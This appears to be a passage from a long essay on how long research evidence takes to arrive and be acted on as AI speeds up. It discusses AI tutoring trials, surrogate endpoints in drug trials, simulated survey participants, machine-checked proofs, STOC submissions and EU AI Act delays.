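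*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a much quicker trial in Sierra Leone that found a much larger effect. Researchers assigned 48 mathematics classrooms in 12 schools to normal lessons or to lessons that used Google's Gemini about half the time. Each class had eight weeks of lessons between 6 October and 5 December 2025. Students with Gemini gained an extra 0.258 standard deviations (interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move an average student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained the most.

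Data collection ended on 10 December, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where researchers register trials in advance. Google DeepMind published the result six months later, on 9 June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The wait for publication was about three times as long as the teaching, much as in Active Site's trial.

Google and Fab AI chose a short trial because schools are making decisions about AI now with very little evidence. They see such trials as a complement to longer research on lasting effects. The model changed even during the nine-week trial, with students using Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three. Students took the final test within days of their last lessons, so nobody knows how much of the gain they kept.

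*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a third trial, which compared sections of the same course at a US university and covered courses with 30 instructors. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

### Why one site is not enough

These three results are compatible because the trials tested different things. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned the lessons around Gemini and put students in pairs, and 69% of students used it for at least the twelve hours requested. In Tennessee, students had to ask Khanmigo for help themselves, and most of the schools already used other mathematics software in the comparison grades. The trials also differed in the students' ages and the outcomes measured. Three trials are too few to show which of these differences mattered, though how much students used the tutor is a plausible candidate.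 Stanford researchers found even less use in two other US districts, according to LA School Report. Students were supposed to spend an hour a week with an AI tutor, but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in the other.

A government that had seen only the Sierra Leone trial might have bought tutors for every school, and one that had seen only the university trial might have banned them. Neither could have protected itself by enrolling more students at the same site. If the true effect varies between sites with a standard deviation of τ (tau), a trial with k randomly chosen sites and n students estimates the average effect with a standard error of about

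√(τ²/k + s²/n)

where s reflects how much individual results vary. More students shrink only the second term. If τ is 0.2, the standard error at a single site can never fall below 0.2, even with a million students, which is too imprecise to detect most of the effects that educational software has produced. With sixteen sites, the floor drops to 0.05.

Results also vary across mammography trials. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, compares MASAI's 29% increase in detection with increases of 4% in a trial that replaced one of two radiologists with AI and 14% in Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. The reviewers calculate an average but advise against using it because the trials addressed different questions.

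Sites can run at the same time, so adding more improves a study without necessarily making it longer. AI labour can help by translating tests, checking incoming data and keeping procedures consistent. Each site still needs its own permissions and local staff, and the study finishes only when the slowest site does.

Differences between school calendars can even save time. A team that is ready in October 2026 has missed the start of the school year in Tennessee. If it needs a full year of teaching, it has to wait until August 2027 and will have results in May 2028 at the earliest. In Brazil, where the school year starts around February, it could finish by December 2027, five months sooner. A Tennessee school board would still have to decide how far to trust the Brazilian result.

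## Replacing the wait with early indicators or simulated people

The Tennessee school board might not want to wait until 2028 for a trial of its own. It could look for an early indicator, an outcome that researchers can measure quickly and use to predict a slow one. For an AI tutor, that might be how often pupils correct their own mistakes in the first month. The board could also try simulated participants, AI models that answer as particular people or groups would. Either could replace a year of waiting with days of AI work, but someone first has to show that the quick result predicts the slow one. Medicine has the longest experience with this, because many treatments take years to show whether they work.

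### Whether better drugs make trials faster

Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to the drugs' modest benefits. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need very large trials to tell whether it is worth taking. Drugs that work well get through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If AI designs many drugs that good, he expects each to take about a year from start to finish. Better animal models or simulations might also reduce the number of attempts.

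In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei asked regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI methods in place of slow tests. His examples include predicting whether a drug is toxic without testing it on several animal species, and building part of a trial's comparison group from data instead of recruiting it. He fears that companies will otherwise have to keep running the old tests long after the replacements work.

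Statistics partly support him. Suppose a trial counts broken bones in two groups of equal size. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference by the usual standard, it needs a total of about

31.4 / (ln h)²

fractures, where h is the fracture rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. If the drug prevents 30% of fractures, h is 0.7 and the trial needs about 247 of them. If it prevents 80%, the trial needs only about 12, though the formula is rough for such small numbers. With 12,000 women, and 1% of those without the drug breaking a bone each year, the weaker drug's trial would take 29 months and the stronger drug's two.

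But two months of data cannot reveal a side effect that appears in the third year, and side effects are no easier to detect when a drug works well. Merck spent 12 years on the osteoporosis drug odanacatib and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug met its targets for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found more strokes among women taking it.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo accuses Amodei of confusing the chance that a drug works, which AI may well improve, with the time a trial takes once it has begun, which depends on recruitment, regulators and the disease. She was responding to an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in which, she says, Amodei predicted one-year trials. In the transcript, Patel supposes that trials take a year, and Amodei says only that they will be much faster but "not infinitely fast". The error hardly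 affects her argument, since Amodei's earlier essay also gives a figure of about a year.

Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers can produce very similar bone loss in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. As a result, 83.7% of osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III, the large final stage of testing, compared with 57.8% of drugs in general. Yet these trials enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures. Only two osteoporosis drugs are now in late-stage development.

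The example shows that confidence in a drug does not shorten its trial. It leaves open whether a much stronger drug would also need years, because a drug with an 83.7% chance of passing may prevent only slightly more fractures than existing treatments. Amodei's argument relies on drugs having larger effects as well as failing less often. It is strongest for diseases where a cure would be obvious within months, and weakest where the benefit is small or the harm comes late.

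Teslo also doubts that AI will find such drugs without many more human trials. Most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, which predicts human responses imperfectly. She wants more small early trials that study how a drug behaves in the body. She cites Australia as an example, where an ethics committee can approve most of these trials without a review by the drug regulator. Industry leaders told her that trials there start dosing patients about twice as fast as in the United States.

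Some readers of her essay in Asimov Press thought she had the wrong kind of AI in mind. One argued that an AI as able as the best researchers could invent better ways to get data, such as very accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. If it could learn from these a hundred times faster than from human trials, and was 99% certain its cures would work in people, the trials might take only a couple of years. And if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy after a few months, hardly anyone would insist on 15 years of follow-up.

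Showing that a simulation is 99% accurate would itself require evidence from people. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 correct predictions in a row to show with 95% confidence that a simulation is wrong less than 1% of the time. Old trials that the AI has not seen could provide some of the test cases, but a drug that works in an entirely new way may have few precedents. The news site Transformer adds that AI cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, could learn from shapes that biologists had spent decades measuring, but no comparable collection exists for cancer.

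Amodei and Teslo both see value in better early indicators, called surrogate endpoints in medicine, which could shorten trials even for drugs with modest effects. Teslo cites a 2015 study suggesting that surrogate endpoints also affect which drugs companies develop. US regulators accepted these endpoints in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but about half for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment.

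### Twelve years to approve a bone scan

For osteoporosis, the early indicator is bone mineral density, which doctors have measured with scans since the 1980s. In 2013, academics began a project called SABRE to show that it could replace fractures as the outcome measured in trials. They needed no new patients, because almost every osteoporosis trial had already measured both. It still took them until December 2025 to get approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

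*Proxy Praxis*, a series on surrogate endpoints from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes how the project spent its time. The data belonged to many companies and research groups, and some had changed hands in mergers. The team had to find each dataset and negotiate its release, which took longer than the science. It had analysed the data by 2018 and then spent seven years going through the FDA's process. It raised about $2 million in total, less than half a percent of the cost of one large fracture trial. AI could have helped to trace and clean the data, and one of the project's leaders thinks more staff would have sped up the project. But the data owners' lawyers and the FDA would still have needed time.

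To validate an early indicator, researchers have to compare treatments as well as patients. People with denser bones have fewer fractures, but that does not prove that a drug that raises bone density prevents fractures. SABRE therefore treated each trial as one data point and compared the drug's effect on density with its effect on fractures. The final collection covered 52 randomized trials and 160,000 patients, according to the bone research society ASBMR.

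Researchers summarise such a comparison with R², the share of the variation in one effect that the other accounts for. It runs from 0, where the effect on density does not help predict the effect on fractures, to 1, where it predicts it perfectly. For spine fractures, and for non-spine fractures as a group, at least one measure of density passed 0.65, a common benchmark for a strong surrogate. R² was lower for hip fractures, partly because they are rare. Doctors have long used blood pressure to judge whether a drug will prevent strokes, yet the R² for diastolic pressure is only 0.58.

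The FDA (2025) accepts the percentage change in total hip density after 24 months, but only in Phase III trials of postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fractures. IFP had estimated that trials using bone density would need only 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. A trial that uses the approved measure needs far fewer patients, but it must still follow each one for two years.

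### How fluoride misled doctors

Regulators had reason to be careful. In the 1980s, sodium fluoride raised bone density more than any other drug. Eight European regulators had approved it for osteoporosis before a trial tested whether it prevented fractures, according to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*.

In that trial, doctors gave 202 women with osteoporosis either fluoride or a placebo for four years, and all of them also took calcium. Fluoride raised median bone density in the lower spine by 35% compared with the placebo. Yet the women on fluoride had 163 new spinal fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that could easily be chance. Outside the spine, the fluoride group had 72 fractures and the placebo group had 24. Fluoride had changed the chemistry of the bone, making it denser but more brittle.

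Bone density is a good indicator for drugs that slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate its growth. IFP reasonably considers fluoride an exception because it does neither, but in the 1980s nobody had the fracture data to show that fluoride was different. An indicator that has worked for ten drugs can fail for the eleventh if that drug raises the measurement in a different way. For the same reason, Amodei wants measures of ageing that a drug cannot improve without slowing ageing itself.

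### Combining several early outcomes

A single early outcome can miss much of what a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several early outcomes to predict a late one. Researchers first use older records containing both early and late outcomes to estimate the average late outcome for people with given early results and a given background. They then use these estimates to predict the late outcome for everyone in a new trial. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treated and control groups.

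When the relationships are linear, the calculation is simple. Suppose a one-year trial of an AI tutor measures mathematics and reading, and older school records show how both relate to finishing high school. (The numbers are invented.)

| Early outcome | Tutor's effect, in standard deviations | Rise in graduation rate per standard deviation | Predicted effect on graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 0.20 | 6 percentage points | 1.2 points |
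| Reading score | 0.05 | 4 percentage points | 0.2 points |
| Total | | | 1.4 points |

The school board would have its estimate after one year instead of perhaps six. For the estimate to be correct, three assumptions must hold:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing that affects the outcomes also affects who gets the tutor, once researchers have adjusted for pupils' backgrounds. Random assignment ensures this.
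- Surrogacy: among pupils with the same background and early scores, those who had the tutor are exactly as likely to graduate as those who did not. The tutor's whole effect on graduation therefore has to show up in the scores.
- Comparability: pupils with the same background and scores are equally likely to graduate in the old records and in the new trial.

Surrogacy fails if the tutor also makes pupils less willing to work alone, and this lowers graduation by two points without affecting their scores. The true effect is then a loss of 0.6 points, but the index still predicts a gain of 1.4. Researchers could not detect the error from the trial's early data, because they would need to know who graduated.

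The older records can also mislead. Determined pupils tend to score well and to graduate, so part of the link between scores and graduation reflects determination. A tutor that raises scores without making pupils more determined will have less effect on graduation than the index predicts. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes inflate estimates and proposes a correction that uses many past experiments.

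Athey and colleagues tested their method on a California job training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and tried to predict them with a formula. They built the formula from data on people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had received the training. Using six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, they came close to the true nine-year effect in Riverside. Their estimate of the effect on average employment also had a standard error 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate, because the formula leaves out random variation in people's later lives.

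This is impressive, but all four sites were in one state and ran the same programme. Athey and colleagues propose building a library that records which early outcomes have predicted the long-term results of each type of programme, so that nobody has to trust surrogacy in a single study. Researchers evaluating a new training scheme could then use an index that had already worked for several similar schemes.

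### Indexes fitted to older technology

Internet companies have probably tested early indicators more often than anyone else, because some run tens of thousands of experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts agreed that the early effect of a change usually has the same sign as its later effect. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest indicator, the early value of the outcome the company wants to predict.

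Most of these experiments tested small changes to familiar products, and two months is not very long. The exceptions often involve the quality of what people see. When Facebook removed some of its clickbait filters for a group of users, they were more active after one month but less active after two years. When YouTube made trashy videos less prominent, viewing fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks, but within three months it was higher than in a comparison group.

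The experts singled out new products and radical changes as cases where simple indicators can fail, and a new kind of AI is often both. For example, where AI can do much of the homework, homework scores no longer match exam scores as closely as they used to, so an index fitted to older records will give too much weight to good homework. In the invented example, if an improvement of one standard deviation in mathematics adds two points to the graduation rate instead of six, the predicted gain falls from 1.4 points to 0.6.

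Researchers need long-term results from at least some people who used the new technology, because more data from before the change would only make the estimate of the old relationship more precise. The same applies to AI companions, where users' early enjoyment fades while their attachment grows. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for building or checking an indicator.

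### Simulated participants

Another way to avoid waiting for people is to simulate them. The simplest method is to describe someone, such as a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio, to a language model and ask how that person would answer a survey. Researchers can also give the model a long interview with a real person, or train it on the choices people made in past experiments.

To test a simulation, researchers compare its answers with those of the people it represents. People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so a fairer score divides the simulation's match rate by the rate at which the person repeats their own answers. If someone repeats only 80% of their answers two weeks later, a simulation that matches 80% of them has done about as well as the person and scores 1.

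Park and colleagues used this benchmark in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, the simulations matched 69% of people's answers. When the same people answered again two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the simulations scored 0.85. Simulations given only a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 0.71. The interviews helped, but much of the score came from how people with similar traits usually answer.

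*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Toubia and colleagues, 2025), a larger set of tests, had less encouraging results. Across 19 studies, it compared real people with simulations built from each person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. The simulations were about 75% accurate, but so were simulations based on demographics alone. The correlation between a simulation's answers and those of the person it simulated was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high even when correlation is low. If most people rate a product four out of five, a simulation that always answers four will be close for nearly everyone, but it won't show who likes the product more.

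Simulations may do better at predicting the average result of an experiment. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 US survey experiments, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The predicted effects tended to be too large, which the correlation does not show because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged. A team could therefore use such predictions to choose the most promising of twenty messages, but not to decide whether the best one has a large enough effect to be worth using. The predictions were also less accurate for large field experiments, which measure what people do rather than what they say.

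Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found other failures when they had ChatGPT answer a US election survey as thousands of different people. The average answers were close to the real ones, but the simulated people disagreed with each other too little, and the links between their opinions and backgrounds were often wrong. The same prompt also gave different results three months later, so a simulation that passes a test needs retesting after the company updates the model.

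In *Nature* in 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a model trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted new participants' choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every case. But when Liu and Ding, at Zhejiang University, replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to pick a particular option, Centaur often still gave the answers people had given in the original task. It may have learned patterns in the data without learning how people respond to instructions, in which case its success would not carry over to a new situation.

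All these tests compare simulations with what people answer or choose over a few minutes or, at most, weeks. A good score on a retest after two weeks does not show that a simulated person can predict the effect of two years with an AI companion. The model can write a plausible diary of those two years, but the diary is a guess unless the model's training data include people who lived through something similar.

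Even a perfect imitation of what people say would repeat their mistakes. Accurate simulations of METR's programmers would have reported that AI saved them time, because the programmers wrongly believed it had.

### When a substitute is good enough

A decision-maker can rely on a substitute if it has correctly predicted the slow result in several human trials, if the new treatment works in much the same way as the ones in those trials, and if the substitute's usual error is too small to change the decision. Suppose the tutoring index was almost always within one point of the true effect on graduation in past trials. A prediction of 1.4 points then means a gain of between 0.4 and 2.4 points, and a school that would accept any gain can buy the tutor. If the errors were often as large as three points, the tutor might lower graduation, and the school needs a longer trial.

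The standard can be lower when a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo. Netflix can reverse a bad change to its website, so being right 95% of the time may be good enough there, but it would not be for an irreversible step such as publishing a model's weights. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) predicts that drug companies will press the FDA for smaller and shorter trials, and sometimes for none, as AI speeds up discovery. The speed of discovery is no evidence that a drug is safe, so it should not affect how much evidence the FDA requires.

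A substitute that falls short of this standard can still help researchers choose which human study to run. A company with twelve designs for an AI companion could use simulated users to remove confusing questions and find the designs that differ most. It could then try four designs on real people for a month and follow users of the two most informative designs for two years. The four should include at least one design that scored badly in the simulation, since otherwise nobody would find out if a good design had been wrongly ruled out.

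Before early indicators or simulated people can replace the wait for slow effects, researchers need early measurements and late outcomes from the same people, preferably from trials that assign the AI at random. For AI tutors, that means short tests without AI in the first months and the same pupils' results years later. For AI companions, it means early measures of attachment and time with friends, repeated after one and two years. Some participants should also answer every question again after two weeks, so that later researchers can compare how well simulations match people's answers with how well people match their own.

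Different teams should use a few of the same measures, because SABRE could test bone density only after dozens of trials had recorded it alongside fractures. They should also ask participants now for permission to contact them again and share their data. SABRE's team spent about five years gathering and analysing existing results. With permissions in place, future AI could begin a similar analysis as soon as the slow outcomes arrive.

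## The time people need to understand results and act on them

Once that analysis is finished, people still have to act on it. A school board that learns in one afternoon that an AI tutor harms pupils may need a year to withdraw it. Uptake has six steps, and AI shortens some of them much more than others.

| Step | What sets its length | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the result | How many other results compete for the same people's attention | Search everything and pass on what matters to a particular office |
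| Check it | Whether confirming it takes a computer, a referee or a second study | Almost everything for proofs and code, little for a study that someone must repeat with people |
| Understand it | How far it lies from what people already know | Explain it and answer questions, at the reader's pace |
| Agree on a response | How many parties must consent and how much they disagree | Draft compromises, which the parties still have to accept |
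| Decide | Meeting dates, notice periods and votes that the law requires | Prepare the papers |
| Carry it out | Staff, contracts, equipment and training | Most of the work in software, much less in a school or hospital |

Some steps can overlap. A ministry can consult schools while statisticians check the data, though the consultation will be wasted if the data fail the check.

### What a machine check settles

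In autumn 2026, AI produced many results that a computer could check almost instantly, which made the time spent on other steps easier to see. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a program that checks Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds. Journal referees, by comparison, can spend months on a long proof.

People also have to trust the checker. De Moura, who created Lean, reports that AI agents have become very good at finding bugs in it, including in its kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Lean's developers now supply four extra kernels, so a false proof would have to get past several different programs.

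These tools help only when a proof comes in a form that a computer can check. About half of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October were unverified at the time, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts had some Lean code. The three papers that OpenAI later withdrew had none. The post also warns that readers need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that nobody had yet done this systematically for OpenAI's release.

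Even a flawless computer check of a proof shows only that the theorem follows from its premises. Suppose a company proves that every AI system meeting certain conditions will let people switch it off. If the conditions contradict each other, no system can meet them, and the theorem is useless even though it is true and passes the check. So someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the claim in ordinary words.

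### The Yang–Mills committee

Five physicists made this comparison for one of OpenAI's largest results. *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), by 4 gravitons, reports that in the last week of October the company announced its September work on particle forces, a proof concerning the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI had taken the proof to a committee led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. The committee included Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a full solution.

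On 3 November the committee was still comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Under pressure from mathematicians who wanted to see the proof, the committee hoped to publish the Lean version the following week, while another 1,147 pages would have to wait (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The code came out on 10 November with part of the material still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*).

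By 25 November the committee had finished with this first proof. Douglas and colleagues found two problems that no proof checker would have caught. OpenAI's original formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so they wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. OpenAI had also not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

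A month is fast for a result of this size, but five people were doing work that others could have shared. Douglas and colleagues still see value in holding a proof back for a short, fixed period so that it can be published with an account of what it establishes. But they think the physics community should set any such policy, and they will not delay releases until it does. They published the rest of OpenAI's material the same day, marked as unassessed. Immediate release with such a label seems better when someone needs to act on a result soon, because outsiders can start trying to understand the proof while the experts compare definitions.

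OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. When *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) was written later that month, independent experts had not finished reviewing the 166-page report and still had to confirm that the Lean statement matched the mathematical claim.

### From a checked proof to an understood one

Understanding can take much longer than checking, even for experts with AI help. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently find even slightly better approximate answers than they do now. OpenAI's models spent an average of three hours on each result in the release, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026).

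The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove this conjecture for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI. When she asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what one component of the proof was for, it had to combine claims from all over the paper to answer.

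Moshkovitz then studied the proof with Astra, several colleagues and Subhash Khot, who had proposed the conjecture. By the end of October she had given two talks on it. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson announced a two-hour public lecture for 4 November, 29 days after the release.

Four weeks is quick, but the release contained 372 families of results. If each family needed four specialists for a month, understanding them all would take 124 years of specialists' time. Most are probably easier than Unique Games, and different groups can work at the same time. But a field with only four specialists would have to go through its results one at a time.

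On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that the proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need 604 days to read it. Two weeks later, *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2026) predicted that reaching a human understanding of the proof would be arduous, and defended the prize's unhurried evaluation. The institute's rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

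People can use some results without understanding why they are true. Number theorists have proved many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis would let them drop that assumption without reading the proof. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results Lean has verified, but he calls this basically an appeal to authority.

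Understanding matters more when people want to go beyond a theorem's exact statement, for example to find out whether a method still works if one of its assumptions is slightly wrong. Decisions about AI systems usually require this, because a real system rarely fits a theorem's assumptions exactly. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026), a physics paper, suggests a compromise for long machine-made proofs, in which physicists check that the formal statement matches the physical claim, then examine enough of the key steps to understand how the proof works.

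### Twice as many papers at STOC

AI can also make important results harder to notice by adding to the number of papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list has 1,665. If each paper gets three reviews, each of the 99 committee members will have to write or delegate about 50, compared with 24 for 800 papers.

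STOC's organisers worry about the quality of submissions as well as their number. *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field, and says these people probably could not answer questions at the conference. The committee therefore limited each author to five papers, ended anonymous submission and made all submissions public. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

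Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of its human authors explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The video requirement moves some of the work from reviewers to authors, who must show that at least one person understands the paper before anyone else spends a week on it.

Conference calendars limit how much time AI can save. Papers for STOC were due on 2 November 2026, and the conference will announce decisions on 1 February 2027 and take place in June. AI may help reviewers read twice as many papers in those three months, but authors will still wait until February for an answer.

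### Late standards and unpatched software

In government, agreement often takes longer than checking or understanding. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, was due to apply requirements to many high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from 2 August 2026. Companies would mostly show that they complied by following technical standards, which turn a general requirement, such as accuracy, into specific tests. In 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025, but the bodies missed the deadline.

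In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. These systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028.

The EU postponed the date partly because the missing standards made the old one hard to defend. Companies had also lobbied for more time, and the Commission wanted to make regulation cheaper. The EU took eight months to agree on the delay. An AI system can draft a standard overnight, but experts and national bodies from many countries still have to accept it.

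Software owners need far fewer people's consent to act, but they also fall behind. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The aim was to let them repair their software before others had similar tools. At the launch, Anthropic wrote that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. This shows how quickly a backlog can build up when flaws become easier to find, though the search was too recent to show how long a typical repair takes.

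To clear the backlog, someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and test that it breaks nothing else. AI can do much of this. Every user then has to install the fix, and a hospital may have to wait until it can take a scanner out of service. Security researchers commonly give a software owner 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. That may be too long if attackers' AI can find the same flaw in a week, but a volunteer who receives 200 reports at once may need more time.

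### What the 17-year figure measures

People who expect slow uptake often say that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. The figure comes from Andrew Balas and Suzanne Boren, who estimated in 2000 that 14% of original research reaches patients, after an average of 17 years. They added up separate delays: about a year and a half for journals and databases to accept, publish and index a study, about six more years for it to reach reviews and textbooks, and about nine more for doctors to use the treatment widely. They based the last estimate on nine procedures, including flu vaccination and eye examinations for people with diabetes.

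In 2011 Morris, Wooding and Grant reviewed estimates of this kind and found that even studies with similar estimates had used different starting and finishing points. The 17-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long any particular result will take. Much of the delay before a study reached the textbooks also dates from a time when doctors could not easily search for new research. AI could remove most of those seven or eight years, but doctors would still need training, equipment and someone to pay for the treatment.

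Some results are also adopted much faster than the average. The British health service adopted dexamethasone on the day the RECOVERY trial announced its result. The drug was cheap, hospitals already had it, doctors knew how to give it, and its benefit, fewer deaths, was easy to understand. A new treatment that requires a new machine and a new speciality has none of these advantages, however good the evidence is.

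### Why institutions may keep AI's effects slow

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect most uptake of AI to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace.

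In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply related reasoning to research. The rate of publication grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, yet they cite several measures by which progress stayed constant or slowed. One possible cause is the growth in papers itself, because scientists can read only so many, and those in crowded fields fall back on famous work and miss new ideas. If so, writing papers faster would do little to speed up progress, since scientists still couldn't keep up with the reading. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that AI will lead to more mistakes, because traditional machine learning had already led to errors in over 600 papers across 30 fields.

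They acknowledge that each measure of progress has flaws. One measure does not count AlphaFold as a disruptive advance. Their account also only partly fits the mathematics of 2026. AI added hundreds of manuscripts in one day, yet experts picked out the most important ones almost at once, because mathematicians had already agreed which open problems mattered. Crowding is probably a bigger problem for papers on questions nobody was waiting to have answered, which may include many of STOC's extra submissions.

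The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank, makes a similar case about business in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. It cites a study of more than four decades of company data, which found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to and still turn them into growth about as well. Growth has slowed for other reasons that affect all firms. EIG suggests that one reason is that good practice spreads more slowly from leading companies to the rest, though the study did not test this explanation.

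One reader replied that sharing an AI system's weights takes seconds and passes on everything the system has learned. This should help with tasks that AI does from start to finish. But a company that copies a rival's AI still has its own contracts, equipment and staff, and may need years to change them.

### Urgency and AI advisers

Institutions can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with dexamethasone and the COVID-19 vaccines. Urgency mainly shortens the time people take to agree and decide, because they accept less consultation and more risk. It helps less with a harm that builds up slowly, such as the loss of a skill, because no particular day seems like the time to act.

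AI advisers could help with both kinds of problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which events keep their usual pace but everyone is awake for only 100 minutes a day. A good adviser would do the reading and arithmetic for leaders, who would still need those 100 minutes to think, argue and persuade each other.

Many leaders cannot use such an adviser yet. Officials who handle secret or personal data are usually not allowed to put it into a commercial chatbot, and governments can take many months to approve a system for such data. Other leaders will distrust the advice, sometimes with good reason. For example, a minister deciding whether to restrict a company's new model should be wary of advice from the company's previous model.

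Judging the advice is even harder. Moshkovitz could tell whether Astra's explanations made sense because she had spent years on the problem. A minister who gets an equally fluent summary of a biology trial lacks that background. The programmers in METR's study were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time. If the minister asks a human expert to check everything, the AI adviser saves less time.

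An office could instead test an AI adviser by scoring its forecasts. This also takes time, because forecasts about events six months away can't be scored for at least six months. By then, a new model will probably have replaced the adviser. Comparing answers from several companies' models may expose some errors, but models trained on similar data can all make the same mistake.

Well-tested AI advisers should save people a good deal of time in noticing, checking and understanding results. They will probably help less with reaching agreement, because many disputes are about conflicting interests. If two ministries each want the other to pay for a new laboratory, an excellent adviser may help each argue its case better without bringing them closer to agreement.

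### Preparing decisions in advance

In an invented example, an agency takes 40 weeks to respond to a new result: two to notice it, six to check it, four to understand it, ten to agree on a response, four to decide and fourteen to carry the decision out. If AI cuts the time for the first three steps by three quarters, the agency saves nine weeks. If the agency prepares well enough to halve the time for the other three, it saves fourteen. With both changes, it responds in 17 weeks.

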